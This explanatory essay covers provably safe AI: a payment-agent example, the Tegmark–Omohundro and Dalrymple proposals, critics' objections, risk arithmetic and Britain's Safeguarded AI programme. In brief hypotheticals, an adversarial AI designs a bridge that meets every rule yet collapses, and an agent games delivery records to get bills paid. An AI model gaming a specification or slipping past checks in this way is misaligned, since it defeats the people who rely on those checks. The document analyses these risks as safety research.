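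That theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent's actions are good. An agent that would make a foolish payment without the attacker's text will still make it when the text is present.

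## From a proved property to safe behaviour in the world

The payment agent provably never sends more than 1,000 units a day, but the company can still lose money through it. Suppose a fraudster emails an invoice that looks like a regular supplier's but gives the fraudster's account number, and the agent pays 900 units into that account. The proof is still correct, because the cap limits how much the agent sends, not who receives it.

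Or suppose the company has three bank accounts and the specification names only one. The agent can then send up to 1,000 units a day from that account and any amount from the other two.

### Three gaps

In these examples the specification does not match what the company wants. The company could replace it with a better one: "The agent sends at most 1,000 units a day from all the company's accounts together, and pays only for goods that have arrived."

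The agent can't see whether goods have arrived. It reads a delivery record that somebody in the warehouse typed in, so a proof that it meets the new specification must assume these records are true. If a worker enters the wrong order number, or the fraudster gets into the warehouse's computer, the agent pays for goods that never came. The specification was right this time, but the model of the environment was wrong. The list of accounts is also part of that model, and it becomes wrong when the finance department opens a fourth account. Improving a specification often makes the proof depend on more assumptions about the world, any of which may be false.

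The hardware may also fail to behave as the proof assumes. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same memory cells repeatedly until bits in neighbouring cells flip. When the payment counter is at 1,000, its value in binary is 1111101000. If the first digit flips to 0, the counter reads 488, and the output check approves another 512 units. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware.

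A longer or cleverer proof about the same program does not close any of these gaps. People have to question the specification, compare the model with observations, and build hardware that resists faults and tampering.

### The case for building on proofs

In *Provably safe systems*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that mathematical proof is the strongest tool people have for controlling an AI more intelligent than themselves. No AI, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. People could therefore let an untrusted AI recommend actions, as long as it proves that each action obeys the rules.

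Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware to enforce this. A device's secure hardware would check that an action meets a formal specification before the device carries it out, an arrangement they call a provable contract. Their example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make the DNA, and spreads the virus with drones. Under their scheme, the design software would release only designs proved safe for humans, and computer chips would run only certified programs. The DNA synthesiser and the drones would also not operate without a proof, so the group would have to defeat several barriers.

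They don't expect the powerful systems deployed in this way to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover useful algorithms, and other tools would turn these into ordinary code with proofs attached. They themselves call this view controversial.

They also write that if a system has no proof of safety, a malicious AI will very likely find a weakness and exploit it. This is too strong as a general claim, because some safe agents can't be proved safe in a given theory. It is more persuasive as advice to designers, who can choose systems they know how to prove safe instead of guessing what an attacker might find.

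### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which David Dalrymple wrote with sixteen co-authors, including Tegmark and Omohundro, divides a safety guarantee into three parts and ranks the ways of supplying each:

| Part | What it does | A weak form | A strong form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World model | Describes what would happen after a given output from the AI | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | A model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics |
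| Specification | States which effects are acceptable | The intuitions of a group of human judges | A formal statement of everything people might want |
| Verifier | Shows how far the AI meets the specification, given the world model | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read |

Without a world model, a proof can cover only the AI's outputs, such as the payments it orders. Proving that the company never pays for goods that did not arrive requires a model of the warehouse and the suppliers, because that property concerns outcomes.

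The highest level in the ranking of world models is to use no world model and prove that the specification holds in every possible world. The proof of the payment cap comes close to this, because it holds whatever the suppliers, the bank and the fraudsters do, provided the program runs as written. But few of the outcomes people care about can be guaranteed in every possible world.

Predicting what people will do is especially difficult. Dalrymple and his co-authors suggest that a model can instead give a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier must show that the specification holds for all of them. This is safer than relying on one prediction, but a large enough set makes some specifications impossible to meet. For example, if warehouse staff might type anything into the delivery records, an agent would have to refuse every payment to guarantee that it never pays for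 undelivered goods.

Specifications have a similar difficulty. A company may replace "the goods arrived" with something easier to measure, such as "a delivery record exists". A delivery record normally means that the goods arrived, but a capable agent under pressure to pay bills quickly might find a way to have records created before they do. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Specifying the behaviour of a whole system can help. For example, one can require that a car never hits anybody, even though nobody can define exactly which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian.

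### Objections about physical systems

Critics of these proposals point out that proofs are about symbols, whereas many of the dangers are physical. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This guaranteed that the program was free of certain errors, but not that every transistor would work or that the landing would succeed. By one estimate, about four fifths of the risk of failure in Mars missions comes from sources other than software.

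For many threats, nobody has a model accurate enough to support a strong guarantee. Proving by simulation that a new virus is harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

Even a perfect model needs the system's starting state as an input. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At the same level of detail, a whole brain would take more than a million petabytes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges in a footnote that the laws of physics alone do not determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that also depends on facts about human cells. The paper proposes inferring these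 facts from data and allowing for uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee.

Some harms depend on people or machines outside the AI system. Somebody can mislead others by posting a genuine photograph with the wrong caption. A chatbot's replies can be misused in a similar way, so to prove them harmless, its developer would have to predict what readers will do with each one. An agent might also send an ordinary request to somebody else's server and trigger an unknown fault there. To rule this out, a proof would need an accurate description of every server the agent might contact.

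A proof may also be about a different machine from the one in use. The buyer of a DNA synthesiser can check a proof about its design, but can't easily confirm that every wire and transistor matches that design. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't even see which program is answering.

### Replies to the objections

Supporters reply that a proof doesn't have to simulate everything. Consider a weight on an ideal spring without friction. Its energy is

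½mv² + ½kx²,

where m is the weight's mass, v its speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the resting point. This energy never changes. If it is at most E, then ½kx² is also at most E, so x never exceeds √(2E/k). With a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre and at most half a joule of energy, the weight always stays within 10 centimetres of its resting point. The proof covers all future times, and nobody has to measure exactly where the weight started.

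This is a good answer to the claim that guarantees always need complete initial data. Engineers use similar quantities, called Lyapunov functions, to prove that machines remain stable. Ammann hopes that AI can train neural networks to serve as Lyapunov functions for complicated systems such as power grids. But the proof about the spring fails if somebody pushes the weight. Nobody knows of a comparably simple quantity that would show that a virus is harmless or that a society is safe from manipulation.

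Another reply is to choose more modest specifications. A DNA synthesiser could refuse every sequence that lacks a digital signature from an authority, rather than work out for itself whether the sequence is dangerous. It could also erase its cryptographic keys if it detects tampering. The signature rule is easy to state and check, though tamper detection depends on physical hardware. The authority still has to judge which sequences are safe, using the same imperfect knowledge of biology.

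The two sides are partly discussing different claims here. A synthesiser that accepts only signed sequences is a realistic aim, and it does not require the whole-body simulations that the critics discuss. But *Provably safe systems* also proposes design software that releases only molecules "provably safe for humans", and the objection that the necessary biological models are missing applies fully to that proposal.

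Supporters also point to the success of ordinary engineering. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, whereas the rate is now below 0.4 percent per decade, thanks to better theory. A proof assistant could check that a new design follows the engineers' rules. However, engineers wrote those rules for designers who want the bridge to stand. An AI that wanted it to fall could look for a design that satisfies every rule and collapses anyway. The rules would have to be much more complete before a proof of compliance protected against such an AI.

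A proof with clearly stated assumptions can be useful even when it covers only part of the danger. Researchers formally verified part of ACAS X, a system that advises pilots how to avoid collisions. Their model assumes that the aircraft respond correctly to the advice and have no mechanical faults. Within those assumptions, the work exposed problems that the researchers then studied further in simulations.

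*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies more generally to the claim that the world is too complex to model. It argues that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This doesn't follow, because a model good enough for an attacker may be far too crude for a safety proof. An attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct mistakes along the way, whereas the proof must cover everything that might go wrong.

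The paper argues more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. Stating the assumptions lets outsiders examine and dispute them, but it doesn't make them true.

Critics predicted in 2024 that AI would not give major help with these problems until it was superintelligent, which would be too late. This was too pessimistic about the proofs themselves, since AI has already written many millions of lines of them. But faster proving does not supply a model of the human body. AI may also speed up the work of building one, but some of that work requires experiments on cells and patients, which take time.

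### A guarantee with numbers

The builders of guaranteed safe AI don't insist on certainty, and accept a proved upper limit on the probability of failure. Suppose a verifier proves that if the company's model of its warehouse and suppliers is right, the chance that the agent pays for missing goods during the year is at most one in a million. Suppose also that the model has a 0.99 probability of being right for the whole year. The total chance of failure is then at most

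0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01000099,

or just over 1 percent. The second term covers the case in which the model is wrong. The proof gives no information about that case, so the calculation has to allow for certain failure. This term is about 10,000 times as large as the first and accounts for almost the entire total.

Here is how some improvements would change the result:

| Change | Upper limit on the chance of failure |
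| --- | --- |
| None | 1.0001 percent |
| The proof's limit falls to one in a billion | 1.0000 percent |
| The model is right with probability 0.999 | 0.1001 percent |
| A monitor prevents failure in nine out of ten cases where the model is wrong | 0.1001 percent |

Making the proof's limit a thousand times stricter changes almost nothing, while either of the other two improvements cuts the total by nine tenths.

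The true risk may be well below the upper limit, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to failure. If failure follows in 5 percent of the cases where the model is wrong, the total risk is about 0.05 percent. But an attacker will look for the cases that lead to failure, so a company that expects attacks shouldn't count on such a low figure.

The guarantee also weakens the longer the model has to remain right. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* considers a model that goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If the proof rules out failure while the model holds, the system meets its specification for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1 percent chance of error each day, the guaranteed probability for a year is 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 2.6 percent. To raise it to 99 percent, the daily chance of error must be no more than about one in 36,000.

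It is hard to collect evidence for such a low error rate. If the company checks its delivery records against the warehouse shelves for 299 days and finds no errors, it can be 95 percent confident that the daily error rate is below 1 percent. For a rate of one in 36,000, it would need about 300 years of records without an error, or one year from each of 300 similar warehouses. The calculation assumes that days are independent and the future resembles the past, but deploying an AI can change how people behave. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of drivers who get used to self-driving cars and then drive more aggressively around them.

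For this reason, the paper recommends monitoring a running system for signs that the model is wrong and switching to a trustworthy backup if they appear. For the payment agent, the backup can be to stop paying and call a person. A car on a motorway can't simply switch off its controller, so it needs a second one that can stop it safely. Developers can also approve a system for a limited period and verify it again before extending its use, which gives the model less time to become inaccurate.

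Several independent safeguards can lower the risk much further. Two checks that each miss one error in 1,000 will together miss one in a million, but only if their failures are independent. Checking an invoice against a second delivery record adds little if a clerk copied that record from the first.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million behind Safeguarded AI, a programme that began in 2024 with Dalrymple as its director. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine British research teams working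 on quantitative safety guarantees as part of this plan.

In late 2025, ARIA cancelled its selection of a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the specialised AI into tools for modelling and proof. It also dropped a planned second round of funding for systems in which software controls physical processes, and made cybersecurity the main application.

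In the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. A gatekeeper protects people only from AI systems that have to pass through it. If attackers can get powerful AI that has no gatekeeper, the systems they might attack need their own protection.

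Cybersecurity also avoids part of the objection about physical models. A program's code is available in full, so a model of it can be almost exact, unlike a model of a virus or a warehouse. Hardware faults and badly chosen specifications are still problems. The change of plan means the programme will test guarantees for physical systems less than it originally intended, but it is not evidence that such guarantees are impossible.

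By December 2026, the results ARIA described were mainly theory, models and tools under development. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams are meant to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. Several of their projects have closed. Another team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. It is now working with companies to build and test AI systems for them.

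The programme Ammann directs is also spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The projects are meant to test whether AI can produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. One of the critics' objections was that someone who receives a proof may not be able to tell whether it is about the system in front of them, and Ammann still lists this as an open problem.

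Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes a further offer of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds a security product. AI will verify the product, and a separate team will then use AI tools to try to break into it. Such attacks can reveal false assumptions behind a proof. An earlier American programme, HACMS, ran similar tests on verified components, including the seL4 kernel. Ammann notes that they withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.
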